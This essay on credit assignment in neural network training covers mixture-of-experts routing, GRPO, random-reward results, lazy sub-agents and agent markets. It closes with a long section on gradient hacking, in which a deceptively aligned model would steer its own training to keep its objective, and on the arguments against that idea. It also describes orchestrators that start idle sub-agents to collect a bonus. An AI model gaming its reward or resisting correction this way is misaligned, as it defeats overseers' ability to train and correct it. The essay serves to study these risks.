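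Schmidhuber thought it unlikely that his algorithm performed gradient descent on any sensible measure of the whole network's error. He tested it on XOR, a task in which the network must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Over 20 runs, it found a solution after an average of about 155 examples of each of the four input patterns. Most of these solutions were unstable and could be lost after as few as five more training cycles. The network took about 674 examples per pattern to reach a stable solution with three hidden units, and never reached one with two. The experiments don't show whether free riders caused the instability.

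### What a derivative leaves out

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change to one part while everything else stays the same, so gradient descent can leave a useful part unused. If unit 2's incoming and outgoing weights were both zero, neither would get an update, because changing one has no effect on the output while the other is zero. Gradient descent would never connect the unit, even if it could have helped to correct the output. Designers usually avoid this by starting the weights at small random values.

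A part can also have a zero derivative while contributing to the output. If the output in the two-unit example were exactly 10, every derivative would be zero, though removing unit 1 would ruin the answer. The derivative measures how much a small change to a part would improve the network, which is different from how much worse the network would do without that part.

Large steps cause a different problem, because all the weights move at once. With a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the first update would take the output from 6 to 18.56 and raise the loss from 8 to about 37. Without unit 2, the updated output would be 12.16 and the loss only 2.3. The update would therefore make unit 2 strong enough to increase the loss, although each derivative was correct on its own. The next update would reverse direction because the output would be too high.

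Training also estimates derivatives from a limited set of examples. If one photograph has the wrong label, a unit that responds only to that photograph can lower the training loss by reproducing the mistake. Gradient descent gives the unit credit for this reduction, even though the unit contributes nothing on new photographs. The calculation also takes the examples as given, while in gradient hacking, if it occurs, a model would influence its own training through its behaviour.

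Some reinforcement learning systems save time by replacing part of the future reward with a learned forecast. This reduces noise but can introduce a consistent error. If the forecast is 5 points too high whenever the irrelevant unit has just been on, then until the forecast improves, the unit gets credit for reward that never arrives. This is a case of internal reward capture in a system trained by gradient descent.

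Gradient descent reduces the loss that the designers programmed, which often includes more than the task. Many systems add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.05 times the square of each weight, unit 2's unused incoming weight of 4 would have a derivative of 0.4 and would shrink slightly at every step. A similar penalty on θ would gradually bring a useless habit back towards 50 percent.

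Other additions can strengthen parts that do nothing for the main reward. Designers might also train a game-playing network to predict the next image on the screen, hoping that this will teach it useful features. A unit that improves the predictions will get credit even if it never affects the score. That credit is unearned if only the score counts, but the designers chose to reward prediction too. The same question arises in networks that route each input to one of several expert modules, where extra terms in the loss can affect which experts get used.

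If the error is in the reward itself, the gradient reproduces it, as difference rewards did with the rover's two optional parts. If a policy gradient trained each part separately, and each part started out switched on half the time, the parameter for the program that fooled the grader would increase by an average of 10 per run, and the parameter for the lens cleaner would increase by 7.5.

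## Where does credit still reach the wrong part in today's training?

Credit still reaches the wrong part in several common kinds of training. In networks made of expert modules, the experts that a router picks get more training, which makes the router more likely to pick them again. This is mostly an early lead that reinforces itself, and only sometimes capture. In language models trained on a final score, every token of an answer shares that score, and details of the update rule can favour tokens that didn't help. In teams of language-model agents, a sub-agent can share the reward while doing almost nothing, which is capture. An orchestrator that starts idle sub-agents to collect a bonus for parallel work is gaming its reward.

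### Experts that improve because the router picks them

A mixture-of-experts network replaces some layers with a set of smaller modules, called experts, and a router. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the router scores every expert, turns the scores into probabilities and runs only the top few. This lets the network hold many parameters without using them all on every token.

Experts learn only from the tokens they receive. In the simplified model that Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse, an expert's update is proportional to its routing probability:

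change in expert i = η × pᵢ × (target − output)

Suppose two experts both start with an output of 0, the target is 10, and the router happens to favour expert 1 by 60 to 40. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step moves expert 1 to 0.6 and expert 2 to 0.4. Expert 1 is now closer to the target, so the router's next update, at the same learning rate, raises expert 1's share to about 62 percent, which increases its learning speed further relative to expert 2's.

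The effect is stronger when the router runs only a few experts, because an expert that doesn't receive a token gets no update from it. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that routers without a balancing mechanism usually send tokens, and therefore gradients, to a small subset of the experts. *Robust Experts* (2025), which studies image networks, calls the neglected ones "dying" experts. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) uses a model with two experts to study how this kind of feedback could abruptly turn an even split between them into an uneven one.

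An expert that has fallen behind recovers slowly. If it has a steady advantage over a single rival, its recovery time in the simplified model is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is its starting probability. An expert that starts with 0.1 percent of the traffic therefore takes about ten times as long to recover as one that starts with 1 percent.

But Xu and colleagues also prove that their model never collapses completely, provided the experts keep learning. As the output approaches the target, the error that drives both the experts and the router shrinks, and the router settles before it sends everything to one expert. The proof only covers experts trained toward a single target, so it doesn't rule out complete collapse in a language model with thousands of kinds of token.

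### Is a favoured expert capturing credit?

The favoured expert's credit mostly matches its contribution. It gained an early lead by luck, but it then learned more than the others. If the designers removed it, the loss would rise, because the remaining experts have had less practice.

Credit can reach the wrong expert when a neglected one would already do better. Suppose the loss on a token is 5 without any expert, 3 with expert 1 and 1 with expert 2, and the router picks expert 1. If the router scales the chosen expert's output by its routing probability, as many do, gradient descent will raise that probability, because more of expert 1's output reduces the loss. Without expert 1, the router would have used expert 2 and the loss would have been 1. This is internal reward capture, because expert 1 gains credit for making the network worse on this token.

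In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in four trained language models, including GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They froze each model, sent the same token through other sets of experts that used the same amount of compute, and measured the probability each route gave to the next token in a correct solution. The router's choices matched the useful routes well on tokens that the model predicted confidently. However, on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, better routes consistently existed, but the router's preferences gave no indication of which routes were better.

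In a large enough sample of alternative routes, a few will beat the standard one by chance, so the better routes are weaker evidence than the router's lack of information. The experiment also measured finished models, not the credit that experts received during training. Its results still fit Yoon and colleagues' explanation that the training loss scores only the route the network actually ran.

### What load balancing does about it

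Designers usually add a mechanism that spreads the tokens out. The standard one is an extra term in the loss, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) writes as

extra loss = λ × n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that expert i receives, Pᵢ is its average routing probability, and λ sets the strength of the term. With four experts and an even split, the extra loss is λ. If one expert takes 70 percent of the tokens and the others take 10 percent each, the extra loss is 2.08 × λ, so gradient descent lowers that expert's routing probability.

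A newer method balances load across experts without changing the loss. It adds a separate bias to each expert's score, and after every batch it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underloaded ones. The bias changes which experts run but adds no gradient to the router.

Both methods give an expert traffic because it is idle, whether or not it is any good. If only the main loss counts, this credit is unearned, so the remedy looks more like capture than the favouritism it corrects does. It is defensible because nobody can tell what an expert could learn until it has some tokens to learn from. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the same loss term both prevents collapse and keeps the hardware evenly busy, and that these aims can conflict because a model may need uneven specialisation. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts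 with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) describes methods that tolerate uneven use, since some experts may deserve more traffic.

Measurements show that balancing helps, but that doing it crudely causes harm. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) compares runs of a small and unusual model with and without balancing. With balancing, the score on RULER, a test of retrieving information from long texts, rose from 10.89 to between 12.79 and 15.52. The loss did not reveal this improvement, since it was 3.0857 without balancing and between 3.0828 and 3.0868 with it.

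The extra loss also makes experts less specialised. *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) measured how much the choice of expert depended on the subject area of the text. Raising the strength of the extra loss from 0.01 to 0.08 and then to 0.4 evened the load but weakened this dependence each time. At 0.4, the load was still less even than with the bias methods, and the experts were less specialised. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) suggests that this happens because the extra loss pushes on every expert's router weights at every token, including tokens the expert never processed. These shared pushes can make the router weights of different experts more alike.

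The set of tokens over which designers require balance also matters. In large training runs, one device often holds a single text at a time. As *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) describes, if that text is a Python program and the device must balance its own load, it has to spread Python over all the experts. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) found that performance got worse when balance was required over these small pieces instead of the whole batch. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) replaced the standard balancing term with one meant to keep similar tokens together. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 14.086 to 13.685 in one model and from 8.517 to 8.304 in another.

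### One score for every token

When a language model learns from a final outcome, the parts in question are the tokens it chooses, or more exactly the habits that produce them. A common method is GRPO, a policy gradient that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers and a grader gives 1 to the two correct ones and 0 to the rest. The average is 0.25. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75, each wrong one gets −0.25, and every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. (Many versions also divide by the spread of the scores.)

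A correct answer may contain a false start, a pointless remark and one decisive step, and all three get the same advantage of 0.75. Say that four of the eight answers include the remark "this is a classic problem", which has no effect on the result. If it appears in one correct answer and three wrong ones, its advantages add up to zero. If it appears in both correct answers, they add up to +1, and if it appears in neither, they add up to −1. Each of these last two cases has a 21 percent chance. Over many questions the remark gains nothing on average, though it can drift as irrelevant units do.

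In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) argues that the useful signal at each decision becomes harder to detect as the sequence of decisions grows, but gives no exact rate. Zhang adds that academic methods mostly train on sequences of about 100 decisions or fewer, while Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reports runs with thousands. Results from short sequences may therefore overstate how well credit assignment works in deployed systems.

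The update rule causes some credit errors, so they don't average out. One common form of GRPO divides each token's advantage by the length of its answer. A wrong answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of −0.25 then gets a penalty of 0.0025 per token. If the model adds 400 tokens of filler, the penalty falls to 0.0005 per token, so the wrong steps are penalised much less. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* that a later version of the algorithm drops the division to stop the model from preferring short correct answers and needlessly long wrong ones.

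Finer-grained credit can reduce the noise. For example, a second model can grade each step, so that a false start no longer gets credit for the later step that corrected it. But the system can game each new grade, as with the planning steps that earned high marks without solving anything. Zhang's survey lists padded steps, redundant tool calls and wordy messages among the results. It also suggests, only as a hypothesis, that methods with many added rewards report smaller improvements than methods with few, because the methods have not been compared on the same tests. Few methods assign credit to single messages between agents. Of the 84 works the survey collected through May 2026, only one explicitly estimates what would have happened without a particular message.

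### Training on random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues tried training with rewards that had nothing to do with the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, reports that in their experiments random rewards improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

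Qwen's gains from random rewards look impossible under policy gradients. If the reward is a coin toss, no token affects it, so training should not, on average, push any token's probability up or down. Llama and OLMo2, models from other developers, roughly matched that prediction, improving little or getting worse. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of competition problems.

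Shao and colleagues blamed clipping, a safeguard that stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far. With a typical limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall only to 0.72. Its upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. A token with a probability of 0.1 is limited in both directions, to between 0.08 and 0.12. Random updates therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. In this model, that included working through problems in the style of computer code, which happened to help.

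If this account is right, it is a clear example of internal reward capture. R was random, so the habit couldn't have contributed to it, but the habit still gained credit through a quirk in how credit was assigned. This wasn't specification gaming, because the random score didn't rise. The case is odd because the habit was useful, so capture raised accuracy on the benchmark.

Later work questioned both the explanation and the benchmark. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. This suggests that the problems were in Qwen's training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model already gave high probability to the memorised answers but not to the required answer format, so accuracy jumped once training strengthened the format.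 On newly generated ten-step calculations, which it could not have memorised, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. Clipping could still have played a part, but on this account it strengthened stored answers rather than a way of reasoning.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings as conflicting and questions whether clipping provides any real learning signal. The review reports a third view, that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that the gains, some of them outside the Qwen family, depend on how strong the model already is. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the dispute is still open. Even so, an improvement on a benchmark older than the model is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward.

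### Sub-agents that share the reward and do little

In ReMA, two agents take turns solving mathematics problems. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. Both use the same model with different instructions, so the parts here are roles, not separate networks. Training gives both roles the score of the final answer, spread equally over every turn.

Zhang and colleagues found that the reasoning agent often returned a blank message or a summary of what the planner had just written. To measure each agent's influence, they hid its message from the model and recorded how much the predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent had much less afterwards.

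| System | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Untrained agents | 75.0 |
| Agents trained with ReMA | 74.4 |
| ReMA with an instruction against trivial replies | 75.6 |
| The researchers' corrected method | 78.4 |

This is capture, because the reasoning agent gets the full score for empty turns when the planner would have reached the correct answer anyway. The messages and influence measurements are stronger evidence of laziness than the scores, because the drop from 75.0 to 74.4 on MATH-500 amounts to three of its 500 problems.

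Sharing the reward is only part of the cause, because ReMA also divides each turn's update by the number of turns. Each turn in a correct two-turn solution gets half the advantage, while each turn in a correct four-turn solution gets a quarter. Empty replies tend to shorten the conversation, so the division favours them. The formula also implies a larger penalty per turn when a short attempt fails, although Zhang and colleagues write that short failures are penalised less. The bias towards short conversations should therefore come from the successful ones, as it does with the length of single answers.

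Removing the division only partly fixed the problem. The corrected method also rewards a step for its influence on the next one, averaged over similar steps in other attempts, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. But a confusing message can strongly influence the next step and make the answer worse, so the method still needs the final score as well as the influence reward.

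Even a sensible division of the reward can mislead the agents. In *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2026) studied simulated battles and robot control tasks in which the team learned its result only at the end. They trained a model to divide that result into a reward for each agent at each step. Following these separate rewards improves the team's estimated total in a one-step task, but may not do so over several steps, because one agent's action changes the situations in which the others later act. For example, a player rewarded only for their own shots has no reason to pass. Bui and colleagues worked out how large this error can be, and their method had the highest average result of those compared on 15 of 16 tasks. Their guarantee applies to the estimated reward, which may differ from the true outcome.

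### Sub-agents that exist to collect a bonus

Idle sub-agents can also result from a bonus for parallel work, regardless of how a team divides credit. Some systems have an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and starts sub-agents to work on the pieces. An untrained orchestrator rarely does this well, so designers may add such a bonus to its reward. If the bonus depends on the number of sub-agents rather than on useful work, the orchestrator can earn it by starting sub-agents that do nothing.

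Suppose an orchestrator gets a reward of 1 for solving a task, plus a bonus of 0.1 for each sub-agent it starts. It could solve the task alone, but it starts three idle sub-agents and earns 1.3.

| | R | V | Extra credit | Contribution to R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lazy sub-agent shares the reward; there is no bonus | 1 | 1 | 1, to the sub-agent | 0 |
| An orchestrator starts three idle sub-agents for the bonus | 1.3 | 1 | 0.3, to the decision to start them | 0.3 |

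The lazy sub-agent has captured credit, and assigning credit by contribution would reduce its credit to 0. The orchestrator's decision raised R by 0.3, so the same rule would leave its credit unchanged. The fault there is in the bonus, which rewards something the designers don't want. Both failures occur together if the three idle sub-agents also share the reward, because each then receives 1.3 for a contribution of 0.1.

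The clearest published example of how to handle this comes from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which could run up to 100 sub-agents. As Zhang's survey describes it, the orchestrator's reward in training was

reward = task result + λ₁ × parallel speed-up + λ₂ × sub-agents finishing

The last term discourages the orchestrator from starting work that never ends, but it wouldn't by itself prevent sub-agents that finish at once because they have nothing to do. Moonshot also used a measure of real progress that padding can't inflate. The bonuses taught the orchestrator to try parallel work, and Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counted. Moonshot hasn't published the schedule or enough detail for others to repeat the training, so it's hard to judge from outside how this design affects idle sub-agents.

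### The return of bidding

Some researchers have gone back to using markets to decide which agent acts and which gets the credit. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a version of Baum's Hayek machine out of language models. As in Baum's design, the highest bidder pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. All the agents use one frozen model and differ only in their instructions, bids and wealth. An agent can bid only when the situation matches its wake-up condition. Agents also pay rent from time to time. The system removes bankrupt agents and adds altered copies of rich ones and corrected versions of failed ones.

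A new agent bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, so it wins at least one turn, and its bid then stays fixed. The researchers also tried bids proportional to wealth, as in the original bucket brigade, but fixed bids worked best.

An agent that does nothing can't easily make money here, because any higher bidder that was already awake would have won the turn itself. An idle agent could still profit if its empty message woke a higher bidder, much as a classifier rule could profit from a message that another rule accepted.

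On a set of mathematics problems, the starting agents, each limited to short outputs, scored 15.9 percent. The average after training was 43.9 percent, still below the 51.9 percent scored by a single agent of the same model without the limits. The paper's main figure, 57.0 percent, comes from the best run. On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5 percent and the single agent 45.0.

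In the finance test, most of the improvement came from rewriting the agents' instructions, and the auction added a little. The average fell from 52.5 to 48.0 without the auction, to 33.5 without copies of successful agents, and to 26.0 without corrected versions of failed ones. Qi and colleagues prove that the surviving bids approach the true value of acting, but the proof assumes that the system keeps producing nearly optimal new agents, and the rebuilt Hayek machine failed to invent good ones.

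Bankruptcy removes a single agent that bids more than its work is worth, but it may not remove a cartel. Payments between the cartel's members cancel out, so it survives as long as it doesn't lose money to agents outside it. The cartel could even become a monopoly, a possibility acknowledged in the paper.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, went further and used the payments to train the models' weights. Each bid is a number from 0 to 1. The highest bidder acts, and its bid is also the fraction of the value that it must pass back to the agent before it:

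value at turn t = reward at t + (next bid × value at the next turn)

credit at turn t = (1 − bid at t) × value at turn t

Suppose a Logger, a Miner and a Smith act in that order with bids of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, and the Smith's action earns 10. The Smith keeps 2 and passes back 8. The Miner keeps 3.2 and passes back 4.8. The Logger keeps 2.4 and passes back 2.4, which the system discards.

This rule alone would still reward a free rider. If an idle agent won a turn between the Miner and the Smith with a bid of 0.5, it would keep 4, more than anyone else, and the Miner's credit would fall to 1.6. To guard against this, the agents learn to bid from a difference reward for taking the turn. At some turns, the system goes back to the same situation, lets the runner-up act instead and plays the episode to the end. If the result is better, the original winner learns to bid less in such situations.

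The researchers compared three small models trained this way with one model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computing for training. The results on new test cases, with standard errors, were:

| Task | One model | Market of three |
|---|---|---|
| Making an iron pickaxe in Minecraft (reward) | 20.3 ± 4.1 | 41.5 ± 5.9 |
| Robot navigation (reward) | 0.52 ± 0.14 | 1.23 ± 0.18 |
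| Research questions (percent correct) | 9.0 ± 2.1 | 21.0 ± 4.1 |

Two further versions of the pickaxe experiment separate the effect of choosing agents from the effect of dividing credit. The full method reached a reward of about 42 in training. When the agents still bid for turns but the method divided credit at random, the reward was 31. When the agents took turns without bidding, it was 15. Choosing the right agent therefore seems to account for more of the gain than crediting the right one, although accurate credit helped too.

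The replays can miss reward capture because the system discards the comparison when both versions of an episode earn the same reward. An agent that wastes a turn without lowering the reward therefore gets no correction to its bid and keeps its share.

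## Could a subcircuit influence its own reinforcement?

In an ordinary sense, every part of a neural network influences its own reinforcement, because each weight affects the calculation that later changes it. Gradient hacking is the stronger hypothesis that a trained model, or a circuit in it, acts to steer those changes. This would be hard for a circuit to do from inside the network, because gradient descent adjusts the circuit along with everything else. The arguments for this difficulty are strong but don't prove it. Steering is easier for a whole model in reinforcement learning, where its behaviour affects which examples and rewards it learns from.

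### Every weight affects its own later updates

The two-unit network from the section on gradient descent shows the ordinary sense in which a subcircuit can influence its own reinforcement. The first training step left unit 2's incoming weight unchanged because its outgoing weight was 0, but it raised the outgoing weight to 0.16. On the second step the error is −2.83, so the derivative for the incoming weight is −2.83 × 0.16 = −0.45. The incoming weight now starts to rise because the first step changed the outgoing weight.

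Unit 2 also reduces unit 1's update by removing some of the error. On the second step, the derivative for unit 1's incoming weight is −8.7 instead of the −10.7 it would be without unit 2, which makes the update almost a fifth smaller.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe this as a feedback loop. The gradient depends on all the weights, so each update to the weights changes the next gradient. They argue that such feedback is fundamental to how networks learn, so removing it would mean using a different kind of learning. The feedback makes training hard to explain, but it doesn't favour useless parts, and Unit 2 gained influence because it reduced the error.

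### From a footnote to a hypothesis

The stronger claim first appeared in a footnote to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper about mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search for ways to achieve an objective. That objective may differ from the training objective. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might perform well only to avoid modification, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. The footnote suggested that such a model could "hack" its own gradient so that training left its objective unchanged.

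Hubinger's *Gradient hacking* (2019) developed the footnote, which he had co-written, into a separate hypothesis. He defined gradient hacking as a deceptively aligned model's ability to steer, by deliberate action, how gradient descent changes it. He was especially concerned about cases where developers could inspect a model only once, at the end of training, because their tools required too many resources. By then, a deceptive model might have steered training towards a version that behaved the same way but no longer did the reasoning that the tools could detect. He suggested inspecting the model throughout training instead.

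He thought the steering might not be very difficult for a model that had come up with the idea. Gradient descent uses only local information, so the model wouldn't have to change which settings of the weights are best overall. It would need only what he called a ridge in the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. In the footnote's example, a network is so brittle that it would perform much worse after any change to its objective, so the gradient might point away from such changes.

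The definition in *Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (Ngo, 2022) emphasizes that the model knows something about the possible course of training that the training algorithm doesn't use when it chooses updates. Ngo later adopted "credit hacking" as the general term for several forms, including gradient hacking and "exploration hacking", which occurs in reinforcement learning.

### Inside the network, or through behaviour

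Hubinger's definition of gradient hacking covers two mechanisms. In internal gradient hacking, a circuit changes the gradient through the network's calculations, while the training data stay the same. In behavioural gradient hacking, the whole model acts so that its training data or rewards change, and gradient descent then works normally with the altered data or rewards.

Internal gradient hacking is the kind that resembles H59, the Eurisko rule that added its name to other rules' discoveries, because in both cases a part of the system affects its own credit. However, H59 could edit the records that determined its score, which a circuit in an ordinary network can't do. H59 also had no purpose, so a circuit that happened to survive training through some quirk of the method would resemble it more closely than a circuit that modelled the training process would.

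Brittleness also makes contributions harder to measure. Suppose Cem, the idle mechanic, holds the only key to the bicycle workshop. Without him the team would earn nothing, so his contribution is 300 euros, and a difference reward would pay him that amount. Removing a part shows how much the system depends on it, which can differ from how useful it is. If the owner cuts a second key, Cem's contribution drops back to zero. In a network, the question is whether training would similarly create a backup that ends the dependence on one part.

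Behavioural gradient hacking is a problem at the level of the whole agent, because credit can follow reward accurately at every step. It is also specification gaming if the model earns a high R in training without achieving V. But if the model deliberately does badly at a task to avoid learning it, R falls, so the usual definition of gaming doesn't fit.

### Why gradient descent tends to remove the circuit

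Suppose a circuit, H, pushes the network's answer away from the target to influence training. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that gradient descent would disrupt H's internal workings and the inputs H relies on. At the same time, it would weaken H's outgoing connections, make the affected part of the network less sensitive to H, and reduce that part's influence on the output.

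A small calculation shows two of these changes. The rest of the network gives the correct answer, 10, and H adds its own strength, 2, multiplied by the weight of its connection to the output, 1, so the network's answer is 12. If gradient descent adjusts only H's strength and its connection, with a learning rate of 0.1, the amount H adds falls from 2 to 1.08, then to 0.70, then to 0.48. After those three steps, training has mostly disconnected the circuit, reducing the connection from 1 to 0.28, but has left its interior almost intact, with H's strength at 1.71.

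Conjecture bases its case on several properties of the method. Gradient descent updates every weight that has a smooth effect on the loss, so H can't shield its own weights. Each update follows the steepest way down, which leaves no slack for H to exploit. The basic method also has no memory, so H can't make up for a high loss now with a low loss earlier or later. (Popular variants do keep running averages of recent gradients, but these don't record past services to be repaid.)

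Genetic algorithms select less precisely than gradient descent. They keep a change that improves the overall score even if part of it does harm, so a harmful circuit can survive alongside a useful one. Conjecture expects gradient hackers to appear much more readily under such methods. This fits the history of classifier systems, where a genetic algorithm could copy a free-riding rule as readily as the rule that produced the reward.

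Redundancy seems a poor defence against gradient descent. Changing only one of two identical circuits might not affect the output, as with the rovers' spare camera, but gradient descent changes both together. Let C(a, b) be the circuits' combined effect on the network, where a and b are their outputs. Suppose that whenever a and b are equal, a small change to either one leaves C unchanged. If C is smooth, a small change to both also leaves it unchanged, because the total effect is the sum of the two separate effects, which are both zero. C is therefore the same for every matching pair, so what the two circuits jointly compute has no influence on the network.

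*Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, a post from the AI research group EleutherAI, argues that a circuit inside a network can't reshape the loss landscape. Part of the hypothesis's appeal comes from imagining an agent in the network that does this, a picture the post finds confused. The post treats the landscape as the training objective as a function of the weights, with all the training data built in. On this definition, a circuit is only a feature of the point that training has reached. The useful question is whether the surface around that point slopes towards keeping the circuit or removing it.

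The practical evidence against internal gradient hacking is thin. The Conjecture post describes a failed attempt to construct small gradient hackers by hand, but notes that the failure might reflect a lack of creativity. A commenter on Hubinger's post described training a network to misread one handwritten digit as another while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. The commenter hoped the error would survive further training on correct labels, but that training fixed it. The commenter hadn't tried very hard and was recalling the experiment a year and a half later.

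### Would brittleness protect an objective?

The argument from brittleness is harder to dismiss because the mechanism needn't raise the loss while the objective stays the same. Hubinger accepts that gradient descent would probably remove the mechanism if the network reached the point of failing. But he claims that training would never reach that point, because the gradient would point away from it.

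Whether that is true depends on how suddenly the failure begins. Suppose training changes the objective in steps of 0.2, and the network fails abruptly once the total change exceeds 0.5. At 0, 0.2 and 0.4, the derivative is the same as if there were no failure ahead, so the next step goes to 0.6 and the network fails. A commenter made this objection to Hubinger's post, and Conjecture likewise argues that a nearby cliff doesn't affect a method that calculates only the slope at its current position.

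A gradual failure does affect the slope, but it also creates pressure to weaken the mechanism. Let x be how far the objective has moved and s the strength of the mechanism. Suppose that, apart from a constant,

loss = −x + ½sx²

The first term is the benefit of changing the objective, and the second is the penalty. If s is 10, x stops rising at 0.1. At that point the penalty is 0.05, and the derivative of the loss with respect to s is 0.005. Because the derivative is positive, gradient descent lowers s, which allows x to rise a little further. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mechanism would take roughly 67,000 steps to disappear.

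In this example, brittleness slows the change without preventing it. The critics are right that any penalty exposes the mechanism to removal, but the pressure can be so weak that training ends first. Random variation between batches of training examples would speed up removal, because each small movement of x incurs some penalty and adds to the pressure on s. A real network would also have many other weights through which training could weaken the mechanism. The equation shows that a penalty alone doesn't guarantee quick removal, but it can't be used to estimate how long removal would take in practice.

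### What the case against it leaves open

Training software departs from the ideal method in several ways. It often caps very large gradients and averages updates over batches, and it can make little progress where the loss surface is badly conditioned. Some networks also have components that gradients can't pass through. Conjecture regards all of these as possible weaknesses, but thinks developers could monitor most of them without understanding the network in detail. For example, repeatedly capping the gradients of the same weights could be a warning sign. Effects that cancel out within a batch would be harder to detect.

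According to the post, better optimisation methods should make internal gradient hacking harder because they leave less slack. This differs from specification gaming, where a better algorithm may find a loophole that a weaker one would miss.

It's also unclear how a gradient-hacking circuit would arise. Gradient descent strengthens circuits that reduce the loss, and protecting an objective from change doesn't reduce the loss. In the comments on Hubinger's post, one participant suggested that training might produce a slightly deceptive model by chance and then gradually make it more deceptive. Another thought it more likely that training would improve general problem solving until the model could work out the strategy. If so, gradient descent would strengthen the circuits involved because their problem solving reduces the loss, and gradient hacking would be a by-product of that ability.

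A reviewer who was working with Hubinger pointed out that each later training update might slightly weaken the mechanism, so lasting protection would seem to require some form of self-correction. The reviewer thought this made sustained gradient hacking less likely, but did not dismiss the possibility.

The hypothesis also assumes that altering the gradient would change what the network learns. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) supports this assumption. The researchers identified a direction in a language model's internal activity that corresponded to an "evil" character trait. They then trained the model on data that displayed this trait, altering the gradient along that direction at every layer and every token.

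| Change to the gradient along the trait direction | Trait score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 90.0 |
| Forced to reduce the trait | 0.5 |
| Forced to increase the trait | 96.1 |
| Removed | 89.6 |

The same changes along a random direction had no effect, so the trait direction mattered. But the researchers imposed these changes from outside, so the experiment didn't test whether a circuit could produce a similar shift while gradient descent was also adjusting that circuit. The last row shows a further difficulty for internal gradient hacking, which is that merely blocking the gradient along the trait direction barely affected what the model learned.

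### Self-reinforcing patterns in imperfect search

A pattern might persist in training without modelling the training process. *Demons in Imperfect Search* (Wentworth, 2020) describes a ball that rolls downhill past small bumps. Some bumps deflect the ball, and it then meets more of whatever lies in the new direction. If the bumps in that direction grow along the ball's path, the ones that steer it most effectively come to control its route. Wentworth calls such patterns "demons", although they need no intelligence.

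In one of his examples, a company's managers choose projects that make them look good. Some of those projects change how the company evaluates managers, which makes it easier for them to look good without increasing profits. The company's search for profit supports a second process that works against that search.

A commenter asked how this differs from getting stuck in a local minimum, a point where every small change makes things worse. Wentworth replied that the important feature is competition between patterns, which selects the ones that steer best. He didn't know which properties of a search produce such competition. The same commenter had offered H59 as an example but came to doubt that it qualified, because Eurisko would probably have stayed stuck with H59 indefinitely, and nothing suggested that better self-crediting rules would have evolved to replace it.

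A programmer writing as DaemonicSigil tested the idea in *Tessellating Hills* (2020), using ordinary gradient descent with a little random noise on this function:

loss = −x₀ + ε(x₁ × pattern₁ + … + x₁₆ × pattern₁₆)

The first term rewards steady movement along x₀. Each pattern is a set of repeating hills made from a few random sine waves, and the small number ε makes the hills weak at first. A pattern becomes stronger as the search moves along that pattern's direction. If its hills happen to push the search in that direction, the pattern becomes stronger and pushes harder.

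For about 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily while the other coordinates wandered. A combination of patterns then began to reinforce itself and diverted the search. By step 4,000, the search was stuck in a local valley and x₀ had stopped rising.

The experiment shows that feedback can trap gradient descent without any agent or plan. It is less clear that the patterns competed, because one commenter got the same result with only one pattern. DaemonicSigil replied that some random starting conditions avoided the trap, but the commenter found that progress in one of these cases also slowed dramatically after about 15,000 steps. The commenter suggested that the search might just get stuck at the first ridge in its path.

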